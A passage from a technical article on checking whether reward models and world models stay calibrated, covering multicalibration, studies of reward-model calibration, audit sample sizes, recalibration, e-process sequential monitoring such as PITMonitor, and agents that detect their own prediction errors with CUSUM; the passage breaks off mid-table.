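The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups, which may be where a developer needs it most. For the same predictor and tolerance, the predictions for a group that makes up 1% of comparisons can be ten times as far off as those for the whole population and still meet the guarantee. A group that is missing from the labelled data may get no protection. Multicalibration is also still an average within each group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of medical questions, where the predictions become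 trustworthy "on average". Errors on questions about one drug could still cancel out errors on questions about another.

### What studies of reward models found

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested preference models on data like their training set. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But calibration got worse at higher scores, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores.

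*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023), from the data company Scale AI, was one of the first studies of what happens when the data change. The researchers tested one reward model on human comparisons between summaries. They randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts, the answers or both, at increasing rates until the text was nonsense. Accuracy fell in every case, more for garbled answers than for garbled prompts. Calibration hardly changed when they garbled only the prompts. With lightly garbled answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavily garbled answers, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text.

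A low calibration error on nonsense doesn't make the scores trustworthy, because the model has low confidence in all its predictions there. The overconfidence on slightly altered answers is more worrying, since a policy also moves away from familiar answers gradually during training. But the study used one older model, and Pikus and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent every kind of shift.

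Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested many more models, using the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark has four answers, one of them correct. Thies and colleagues converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best answer using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers, and computed the ECE with ten bins. Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in mathematics can make an answer entirely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

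The test is a limited measure of human preferences for two reasons. First, its labels mark the correct answer, but a preference model should predict people's votes. If 65% of people would choose the correct answer, a model that predicts 65% looks underconfident on this benchmark. Second, because each question has one correct answer out of four, a model that gives every answer 25% would get an ECE of zero.

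Testing choices among four answers is still worthwhile for products that generate several candidates and return the best. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on the top choice. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair splits 50–50, so a model that scores all three answers equally gives the correct probability for each pair. But it also predicts that a third of people will rank B first, when only a sixth do.

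### The chance of winning a comparison and the chance of happening

Bradley–Terry training causes a different problem in world models. Developers can train a language model to list the possible outcomes of an action with a probability for each, and they may use comparisons as feedback. In each comparison, a judge reads descriptions of two outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. Suppose a pushed cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When a judge compares "left" with "middle", left wins whenever the cube went left, and middle wins whenever it went right, because the middle is closer to the right. The other two pairs also split evenly. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model therefore gives each outcome a probability of one third, which matches the win rates exactly but assigns 33% to an outcome that never happens.

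Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a simulated robot that pushes a cube past a protected object (*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*). For each push, they ran all 80 combinations of hidden friction, control delay and position error, so they knew the exact frequency of all 12 outcomes. On new layouts, their starting model's hazard probabilities were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. After further training on truthful comparisons, the probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred rose from about 1% to between 33% and 43%. More comparisons didn't help, because the training objective caused the distortion. An objective that took the judge's rule into account caused almost no distortion with the same comparisons.

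The robot went ahead with a push only if the predicted hazard was below 23%, a threshold chosen for the original model. After Bradley–Terry training, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold fixed most of this problem, but that required the true frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of the distortion remained, but decisions were only slightly worse on average. The evidence comes from one simulated task, one small language model and one kind of judge.

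The study also shows how ECE can understate a problem. In the distorted models, ECE was about 0.04 when computed over the separate outcomes, because the probabilities of many outcomes were each wrong by a few percentage points. It was 0.08 to 0.10 when computed for the total hazard probability, which the robot used.

### Why audit labels must be a random sample

Labels cost money, so developers often choose the comparisons they expect to improve the reward model most. This is sensible for training but makes a calibration check unreliable. In the earlier example, people chose the favourite 85% of the time on everyday topics and 60% on medical ones. If a selection rule draws half its comparisons from medicine, the observed rate is 72.5%. A model that is calibrated on average in deployment then looks 7.5 points overconfident, and a different selection rule could hide real miscalibration.

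*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that judge in place of people. A judge's error on a comparison is the difference between its probability and the true human probability. Calibration means only that these errors average to zero among comparisons with the same stated probability. Selecting some comparisons more often than others gives their errors more weight, so the errors may no longer cancel. Du and colleagues developed a selection method that allows for the judge's bias and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges. The estimated loss of the resulting policy was 29.1% lower than with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons.

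A developer who wants extra labels from a rare group can sample that group at a higher, recorded rate and weight its results down when computing the overall figure. The sampling within each group still has to be random.

The number of labels depends on the size of the gap. To test a predicted rate p₀ when the true rate is p₁, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the gap, a developer needs about

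n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

labels. For ten groups, the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with 2.81. For a predicted 80%, this gives:

| True win rate | Labels for one test | Labels per group, ten groups | Total for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (gap of 5 points) | 718 | 1,126 | 11,260 |
| 65% (gap of 15 points) | 87 | 134 | 1,340 |

The 200 labels in the running example are more than enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but they would detect a gap of 5 points only about 40% of the time. At the prices reported earlier, $0.10 to $1.55 per label, the largest audit in the table would cost between about $1,100 and $17,500. Scoring a large random pool first, then drawing the audit sample from the comparisons that the model rates near 80%, saves money. The formula assumes independent votes and a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating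 the test every week as labels arrive would raise the false-alarm rate and requires other methods.

With 100,000 labels, by contrast, even a gap of 0.3 percentage points is statistically significant, though it probably doesn't matter. Valentin suggests setting a tolerance beforehand. For a predicted rate of 80%, a developer who accepts a 3-point gap would raise an alarm only if the data show that the true rate is below 77%. A result of 130 wins out of 200 would still raise it, because 65% is four standard errors below 77%. Valentin also describes one-sided tests that reject only overconfidence. These suit systems where underconfidence is harmless, but a reward model that underestimates how strongly people reject a dangerous answer has a fault worth detecting.

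### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b, fitted to labelled comparisons:

corrected p = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

For a Bradley–Terry model, ln(p / (1 − p)) is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, b should be zero; otherwise, swapping them would change the prediction. In the running example, a is 0.62/1.39, or about 0.45, which turns 80% into 65%. Histogram binning instead replaces each prediction with the observed win rate in its bin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used half of each dataset to correct two open reward models this way, and the corrected probabilities matched the observed rates better.

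Fitting the correction takes few labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, about a hundred were enough for the reward to reach its best quality on fixed data. But the correction can fail when the data change. The researchers fitted it to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems and then froze it. When they trained a policy only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the reward gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, while 17% were correct.

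Recalibration helps when a decision depends on the probability itself. Suppose a product sends a comparison to a human whenever the model's confidence is below 70%. The comparisons in the running example would skip review at the stated 80% but be reviewed at the corrected 65%. A product that only returns the top-scoring answer will behave as before, because recalibration doesn't change the ranking. In policy training, multiplying all leads by 0.45 has the same effect as raising the penalty weight β from 1 to about 2.2. The policy moves less from its starting point, but it still shifts toward the same flawed answers.

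A single correction also can't fix the probabilities for the medical questions in the earlier example, because across all questions, the model's 80% predictions are already correct 80% of the time. Fixing them requires separate labels for that group or a method such as CaLLM.

Even perfect probabilities don't measure how much a choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two cases in which nearly everyone rejects the same answer, one because it has an obvious spelling mistake and the other because it contains dangerous medical advice. Bradley–Terry gives the preferred answer the same score lead in both cases, so training on these scores rewards a policy as much for avoiding the spelling mistake as for avoiding the dangerous advice.

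A correct prediction of 65% also doesn't show why people disagree. Every user might be slightly unsure, or 65% might always want a short answer and 35% a long one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements between annotators came from causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, and that standard reward models failed to account for them. To find out whether users fall into two groups, the developer needs repeated votes from the same people. If they do, it may be better to offer two styles.

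## Scoring each prediction in turn and checking continuously for failure

The sample sizes in the previous section hold for one test on a number of labels fixed in advance. But after deployment, votes keep arriving, and the developer wants to learn of a fault as soon as possible. Statisticians have developed methods that score each forecast when its outcome arrives and keep a running total of the evidence, which anyone may inspect at any time.

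### Judging a model by the forecasts it issued

Dawid (1984) named this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. The model makes a forecast, the analyst scores it once the outcome is known, and the cycle repeats. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, sum up the main rule as "no peeping", meaning that no forecast may use the outcome it predicts. This avoids the leniency of checks that fit and judge a model on the same data.

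Dawid's other rule, the weak prequential principle, is that the verdict on a model should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Dawid and Vovk point out in *Prequential probability* that an ordinary significance level breaks this rule. It is a probability over outcomes that did not occur, so it can depend on forecasts the model never had to make.

The principle suits deployed AI systems because the analyst needs only a log of predicted probabilities and votes, so the reward model can be a black box. The policy's outputs may change from week to week, even in response to earlier votes, because each forecast is compared only with its own outcome. For a reward model that runs only in training, the developer has to freeze its weights and record its predictions before collecting the votes.

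Dawid and Vovk also allow an analyst to check calibration on a subset of the predictions, provided that a rule picks each one before its outcome is known. The analyst could check only medical questions, for example, but not only the comparisons that users later complained about, because even a perfect forecaster would appear miscalibrated on those.

### The log score

The log score penalises a forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. With the running example's 80% forecast, the penalty is 0.22 nats when people choose the favourite and 1.61 when they don't. If the model were right, the average penalty would be

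0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50 nats per label.

With people choosing the favourite only 65% of the time, it is

0.65 × 0.22 + 0.35 × 1.61 ≈ 0.71 nats per label.

Always forecasting 50% gives an average log loss of 0.69 nats, so by this measure the model has become slightly worse than a coin toss. Forecasting 65% would give an average loss of 0.65.

The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, but some plausible alternatives are not. Suppose an analyst penalised each forecast by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. When the true rate is 65%, the expected penalty for forecasting f is 0.65 × (1 − f) + 0.35 × f, which is lowest at f = 1, so a model that claimed certainty would score better than one that forecast 65%. The Brier score avoids this by squaring the difference. It differs from the log score mainly in how it penalises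 confident mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty is 6.9 nats when a 99.9% forecast fails and infinite when a 100% forecast fails.

Bradley–Terry training minimises this same log score, so a developer already has a figure from held-out training data to compare with deployment. However, the average penalty can rise without any fault in the model. If users start asking questions on which opinions are more evenly divided, a perfectly calibrated model will move from 80% forecasts to, say, 60% forecasts, and its average penalty will rise from 0.50 to 0.67. It is safer to compare the observed penalty with the one that the model's own probabilities imply. In the running example, the implied penalty is 0.50, and the excess of 0.21 indicates a problem.

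### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An excess can also arise by chance, so the developer needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the developer tests each day's votes and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. If the model is sound, the chance of a year without an alarm is 0.95³⁶⁵, or about seven in a billion, so a false alarm is practically certain. If the developer instead tests all the votes collected so far each day, successive tests share data, and the chance of a false alarm within a year is a little under one half. That chance still rises towards certainty as monitoring continues.

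*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses a simulation of loan monitoring to show how repeated checks make an error more likely. Each month for 36 months, the simulation computed an ordinary 95% interval for a quantity that never changed. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only about 15% of runs. Dividing the 5% error rate by 36 brought that figure back to about 95%, but this works only if the number of checks is fixed in advance, and a deployed model has no set end date.

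Testing only at the end of a fixed period can miss failures along the way. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, they may look fine over the full year. If the forecaster checks after six months and sees the bias, the usual p-value is no longer valid, because the data influenced when the test took place.

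### From a bet to an alarm

The remedy is to treat the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model at odds that are fair under the model's probabilities. The gambler starts with £1 and can never go into debt. If those probabilities are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the model.

Each bet needs a rival forecast. Write p for the probability that the reward model gives to what happened, and q for the rival's. The bet multiplies the gambler's money by q/p. Suppose the rival forecast is that people choose the favourite 65% of the time, against the model's 80%. When a person chooses the favourite, the money is multiplied by 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125. When a person chooses the other answer, it is multiplied by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. If the model is right, the average multiplier is

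0.8 × 0.8125 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 1.

A quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true is an e-value. Multiplying the e-values together, one label after another, gives an e-process, which is the gambler's running fortune Eₙ. In 1939 Jean Ville proved what is now called Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true,

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the chance that the fortune ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty, however long the betting goes on. Suppose the chance were 6%. A gambler who started with £1 and stopped on reaching £20 would then expect to end with at least 0.06 × £20 = £1.20, but fair bets cannot produce an average profit. A developer can therefore check the fortune after every label and raise an alarm the first time it reaches £20.

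If people really choose the favourite 65% of the time, the logarithm of the fortune grows on average by

0.65 × ln 0.8125 + 0.35 × ln 1.75 ≈ 0.061 per label.

Reaching 20 takes a total of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 49 labels. With so few labels, the timing varies a lot by chance, and about one in ten faults of this size would still be undetected after 100 labels. The fixed-size test in the previous section needed 87 labels for a 90% chance of detection, and it allowed only one look at the data. By 200 labels, with 130 votes for the favourite and 70 against, the fortune would be about £195,000.

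The growth rate of 0.061 nats is also the gap between the model's log score, 0.708, and the rival's, 0.647. The logarithm of the fortune is always the rival's total lead over the model in log score, so an alarm at a fortune of 20 means that the rival is 3.0 nats ahead. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) traces this reading of an e-process, as a contest between two forecasting systems on the observed data, to Dawid's 1984 paper.

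The same method can include the 3-point tolerance described earlier. Using 77% instead of 80% as the denominator keeps the average multiplier at or below 1 whenever the true rate is at least 77%. If the true rate is 65%, the alarm then takes about 81 labels to trigger instead of 49.

### When the size and start of the fault are unknown

The gambler above knew that the true rate was 65%. In practice nobody does, and there are two ways to bet without knowing it. One is to estimate the rate from past votes and use the estimate to bet on the next vote, as Arnold and colleagues do. The estimate must use only earlier votes, and the gambler must never stake everything, since one loss would leave nothing to bet with.

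The other way is to use a mixture, in which the gambler splits the £1 among many rival forecasts and lets each share grow or shrink by itself. The total is still an e-process, because an average of fair bets is fair. In the running example, a stake spread evenly over every rate from 0% to 100% reaches £20 after about 83 labels, 34 more than if the gambler had known the rate. The same mixture would also catch an underconfident model.

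A fault that begins long after release takes longer to detect, because the bet on 65% loses about 0.054 nats per label on average while the model is sound. After 1,000 labels with a sound model, the gambler has almost nothing left. A fault that starts then would take roughly 940 further labels to detect, most of them needed to win back the losses.

Starting a fresh bet at every label avoids this. The gambler reserves 1/(t(t + 1)) of the original £1 for the bet that begins at label t. These shares add up to 1 over an endless sequence, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The bet that begins at label 1,001 starts with only about a millionth of a pound, but it carries no earlier losses and reaches £20 about 276 labels later.

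The developer can detect failure faster still by giving up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. Xu uses a scheme, developed by Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo, that starts a new bet with a full £1 at every step and adds up the fortunes from all the bets. Even when the model is sound, the total will eventually cross any threshold, but reaching a threshold of £10,000, for example, takes at least 10,000 steps on average. At 200 labels a week, that means no more than about one false alarm a year on average. The fault in the running example would trigger an alarm within about 150 labels, no matter how long the model had been sound before. Which guarantee is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

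### PITMonitor and the detection of change

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a monitor called PITMonitor, named after the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT is the position of the outcome within the forecast distribution. If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature, the PIT is the probability it gave to a temperature no higher than the one that occurred. A calibrated model's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no vote, a randomised PIT is what Covington and Miller call a u-value.

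For each new outcome, PITMonitor does the following:

1. It computes the PIT and ranks it among all the PITs so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. It converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1 and notes which of 100 equal bins the number falls in.
3. It computes an e-value, which is 100 times the share of earlier numbers in that bin. To avoid a share of zero, every bin starts with a count of one.
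4. It updates the total by the formula Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))), which covers a bet started at every past label without storing them separately.
5. It raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 20.

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial data stream in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes at a known point. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples made the forecasts. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden in one scenario and gradual in another. In the third, it affected a small region of the inputs at first and spread in steps. The table compares PITMonitor with three older drift detectors, which Farran ran at their default settings. Each delay is the average number of outcomes between the change and the alarm.

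| Detector | False alarm before the change | Detected (sudden / gradual / spreading) | Delay (sudden / gradual / spreading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |

PITMonitor missed no change, since it had already raised a false alarm in the remaining 3.8% of streams. Four other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. But ADWIN, which compares averages over a window of adjustable length, did better than PITMonitor on every measure. PITMonitor's advantage is a guaranteed limit on false alarms, however long it runs. ADWIN's 0.9% comes from 2,500 outcomes of one artificial stream, and its error rate can grow as the stream gets longer. The experiment was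 too short to show how much that matters.

PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 outcomes for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For spreading changes the error was over 1,800, because the estimate usually fell where the change was strongest.

PITMonitor detects change, so it does not flag a model that was wrong from the start. Suppose the running example's reward model has been overconfident since release. Its PITs are non-uniform from the first label, but their distribution never changes, so the ranks stay evenly spread and PITMonitor misses the overconfidence. Arnold and colleagues test whether the PITs are uniform, so their method would detect it. A developer who already knows and accepts a model's faults might prefer PITMonitor, but testing the stated probabilities themselves seems the better first choice for a newly released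 reward model.

An alarm from PITMonitor doesn't always mean something got worse. It can follow an improvement in calibration or a shift in the mix of inputs. If medical questions grew from a fifth of the traffic to half in the earlier example, the overall rate would drop from 80% to 72.5% and PITMonitor could raise an alarm, although the model was no worse on either medical or everyday topics. Farran also warns that PITMonitor may miss a change that comes after a long stable period. New PITs gradually become part of the history they are ranked against, so the signal fades, and the bins adapt slowly because they are full of old data. PITMonitor may miss brief faults for the same reason.

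### Outcomes that arrive late

Multiplying e-values requires each bet to be fair given the results of all earlier bets. Outcomes that arrive late can break this condition. Suppose a model predicts every day whether a certain user will still be a subscriber in 90 days. Even if the model is calibrated, a single cancellation can make up to 90 of these forecasts wrong together, and multiplying their e-values would count that one event up to 90 times.

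Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, faced this problem with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Forecasts of annual inflation made in January and February cover mostly the same months, so one price shock affects both. They used a method from Arnold and colleagues that, for 12-month forecasts, splits the sequence into 12 streams, one for each calendar month, so that forecasts within a stream don't overlap. Each stream has its own e-process, and the test averages the highest values that the 12 e-processes have reached so far. For a delay of h steps, the threshold for this average is the usual one multiplied by e × ln(h), where e ≈ 2.718. With 12 streams and a 5% false-alarm rate, the average must reach about 135 instead of 20. Each stream also has only a twelfth of the data, which for the United States meant fewer than 40 forecasts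 from almost four decades.

A second remedy is to keep a single product and shrink each e-value by a correction factor. Grob and colleagues note that this factor can become so small that the test loses most of its power.

Despite these drawbacks, sequential testing provided information that a single test over the whole period often missed. Calibration failed in distinct episodes. One family of models was overconfident, most clearly in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the surge of inflation after the pandemic.

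Lateness alone is less serious than overlap. If annotators return votes on unrelated comparisons a week late, the developer can still multiply the e-values as the votes come in, as long as it fixed the bets beforehand. The order of arrival also must not depend on the outcome. If dissatisfied users answer within minutes and satisfied ones within days, the early votes will make a sound model look bad.

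### Separating the overall level from the slope

An alarm is more useful if it shows what kind of change has occurred. Xu's monitor does this for models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance. The model then underestimates the probability of early payoff, but it may still rank the loans correctly.

Xu writes the true probability in the same form as Platt scaling, σ(α + βθ), where θ is the log-odds that the model states. The intercept α sets the overall level, and the slope β equals 1 if the spread of the stated log-odds is right. The monitor separates the two by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and asking which loans they were. Take two loans, A and B, of which exactly one ended early. The probability that it was A is

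σ(β(θ_A − θ_B)),

and α has disappeared. The same cancellation happens with thousands of loans, so the slope test is unaffected by any change in the level.

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a slope added. A reward model that compares pairs therefore has no level to monitor, only a slope, which is about 0.45 in the running example. The distinction between level and slope matters more for a model that predicts a reaction to a single message, such as the one Han and colleagues trained on heart emojis. If the app's designers made the heart button larger and hearts doubled, the level would change, but the model might still predict just as well which messages get hearts.

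The calibration slope can fall while the ranking stays the same. For example, doubling all of a model's stated log-odds halves the slope without changing the order of any two items. A fall in the slope shows that the scores have become a weaker guide than their size suggests, but the order has to be checked separately.

Xu tested the monitor on 1.3 million American mortgages from 1999 to 2025, reserving the data from 2016 onward for a final test. Xu retrained one model every January and froze another. In the final test, the level monitor raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but the test for an unacceptably low slope raised none. The appropriate response to this pattern is to adjust the level rather than rebuild the model. A more sensitive test for any change in the slope signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019.

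Many lenders instead track the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen loan that ended early above one that didn't. Xu found that a model with a constant slope would reproduce 70% to 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUC, so most of that variation was not evidence that the scores had become less informative.

The slope test is slow because it ignores the level. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, Xu's version of the test, designed for such breaks, detected 99% of them, but with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates deviations from the expected score, took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had risen sharply.

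### Use on reward models and world models

No published study appears to have run an e-process on a deployed reward model's forecasts of human votes. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of many reward models, but on a fixed benchmark. The closest work uses the same mathematics for other purposes. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to measure a language model's performance with as few human judgements as possible. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) accumulates a verifier's scores to decide when a system that generates and checks answers may release one. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how the verifier scores failures, whereas a monitor for a reward model would have to test the scorer, which is the reward model itself.

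The same mathematics applies to votes, because each vote is a yes-or-no outcome with a stated probability. The labels must still be a random sample. Several votes from one person can still cause false alarms, but taking only one vote per person avoids this.

To monitor several groups at once, such as ten languages, a developer can run a separate e-process for each and average them. The average is also a valid e-process. If one language develops a fault, its fortune then has to reach £200 instead of £20 to raise an alarm. With the bet on 65%, this takes about 87 labels in that language. The fixed-size test with a Bonferroni correction needed 134 per group, but it did not require a guess at the true rate.

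World models are in some ways easier to monitor, because their outcomes are observed without extra labelling. But an observation such as a camera image has thousands of dimensions, while a PIT or a rank is computed from a single number. For maps of wind speed, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, reduce each real or simulated map to a simple summary, such as the mean or variance of wind speed over the map. They then rank the real map's value among the simulated values. They recommend using several summaries, because each reveals a different kind of error.

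The same method could work for a robot. At each step, the world model simulates 19 possible next images, and the engineer measures the distance between gripper and object in each. If the model is right, the real distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 distances, so it should be the smallest or largest 10% of the time. If the simulations vary too little, it might be the smallest or largest 25% of the time. A bet on 25% then multiplies the fortune by 2.5 when the real distance is the smallest or largest and by 0.83 otherwise, and the fortune reaches £20 after about 32 steps. Valentin runs a similar monitor on a robot that represents its position as a cloud of possible points. The monitor checks how often the true position falls on a given side of a line through the cloud and raises an alarm only for overconfidence.

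These products are valid for forecasts one step ahead. A planner relies on predictions many steps ahead, which overlap like the 12-month inflation forecasts, so testing them requires separate streams and a higher threshold.

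## Agents that test their own models and hand back control

The monitors in the previous section can run inside the agent as well as on a developer's server. A robot's controller receives every observation first and already has the prediction to compare it with, so it can detect a failed prediction within a fraction of a second. If the robot makes 20 decisions a second, it takes 1,200 actions in the minute an engineer might need to respond to an alert. The agent can respond immediately by stopping, asking a person what to do or switching to a fallback.

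How well an agent can test its own model depends on what the model predicts. It can check a world model's prediction against the next observation. It can't directly observe what a person wants, so it has to check whether any goal it can represent would explain the person's orders, demonstrations and corrections.

### Prediction error over several steps

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning method that learns a world model and trains a policy mostly on experience that the model simulates. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running alongside the policy. At each step t the model predicts the next n observations, and once those steps have passed, the monitor computes the average error

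eₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to n,

where x̂ is the predicted value and x the observed one. They used n = 16 and computed the same figure for the predicted reward. At 20 steps a second, the full error for a given moment is available 0.8 seconds later. Their reason for treating a large error as a warning is that the policy and the world model learned from the same data, so a situation that is new to one is probably new to the other. They state this as an assumption.

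In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. In another test, a broomstick struck a real 600-gram drone in flight. The error peaked, then returned to its earlier level as the drone regained its balance.

A third test shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. A simulated robot arm was holding a ball in place when the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. Earlier in the same run, the error had reached about 1.5 while the undamaged arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have stopped the arm before the fault occurred.

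In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used a threshold that adjusts itself. They tracked the recent mean and standard deviation of both errors and raised an alarm when either error was more than three standard deviations from its mean. They don't report a false-alarm rate. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one reading in 370 would cross the threshold by chance, or one every 18 seconds at 20 readings a second.

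After an alarm, the agent retrains its world model and policy on new experience only. The table shows how long this took.

| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Close to normal within 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time) |
| Simulated four-legged robot | One leg's motors limited to a third of their speed | Steady walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
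| Model car | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes), full reward after about 40,000 |
| Model car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps |

The study also shows a run in which the four-legged robot's measurements never settled and the system gave up retraining.

The socks made the car spin out in corners and cut its reward by about 20%, but they hardly changed the average prediction error. The error in the car's turning speed had jumped, but averaging it with the other errors hid the jump. If a robot has 20 measurements with equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 10%. In the 2025 experiments, too, the average error after some changes looked no different from noise, although individual measurements often showed the change. Monitoring each measurement separately would catch more faults, but it would also raise the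 chance of a false alarm.

After retraining, the car's prediction losses returned to their earlier level, but it drove slightly slower and earned slightly less reward. When the alarm stops, the model fits the new conditions, but the robot may still perform worse than before.

Retraining is also risky because a reinforcement learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a factory inspection robot with a damaged joint may only need to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet has to keep adapting. Prediction error alone isn't enough to choose the right response, because it doesn't measure danger. In a car, for example, a sideways error is usually more serious than an error along the direction of travel, which the driver can correct more easily.

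### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

A threshold on single readings reacts to isolated spikes and may take a long time to catch a small but lasting rise. The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the readings up instead. Write zₜ for the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its usual mean. The test keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

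and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the constant k at every step makes the total drain away while errors are ordinary. The total also can't fall below zero, so a long period without faults doesn't delay the detection of a later one.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses k = 0.5 and h = 8. A fault that raises the error by one standard deviation then adds 0.5 per reading on average and triggers the alarm after about 16 readings. A fault that raises it by three standard deviations takes about four. A single spike of three standard deviations adds only 2.5, which the next five ordinary readings cancel out. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, a false alarm would occur about once in 19,000 readings. Real prediction errors tend to come in runs, which makes false alarms more common.

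Yang trained a simulated walker with DreamerV3 and doubled gravity partway through each run. Every 100 frames, a monitor recorded the model's dynamics loss, which measures the gap between the state the model predicted and its estimate of that state after the observation arrived. This loss changes as the agent learns, even when nothing is wrong, so Yang compared each reading with the previous 100 readings rather than a fixed baseline.

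In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, or 2 to 10 readings, and there were no false alarms before it. However, the agents ran for only about 40,000 frames before the change, so the three runs gave about 1,200 readings in total, too few to rule out a false alarm every few hundred readings. Yang also tested only abrupt changes, and the moving baseline may hide gradual ones. If a joint stiffens over several weeks, the baseline rises along with the error and the test may never react.

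DreamerV3 trains on a store of past experience called a replay buffer, and after a change most of that experience is out of date. When an alarm occurs, Yang's method keeps the model but cuts the buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000. The table compares this with two alternatives by average return (the total reward per episode) over three runs. To compare only the responses, Yang triggered them at the known time of the change instead of waiting for the detector.

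| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | Keep all experience | 268 | 256 |
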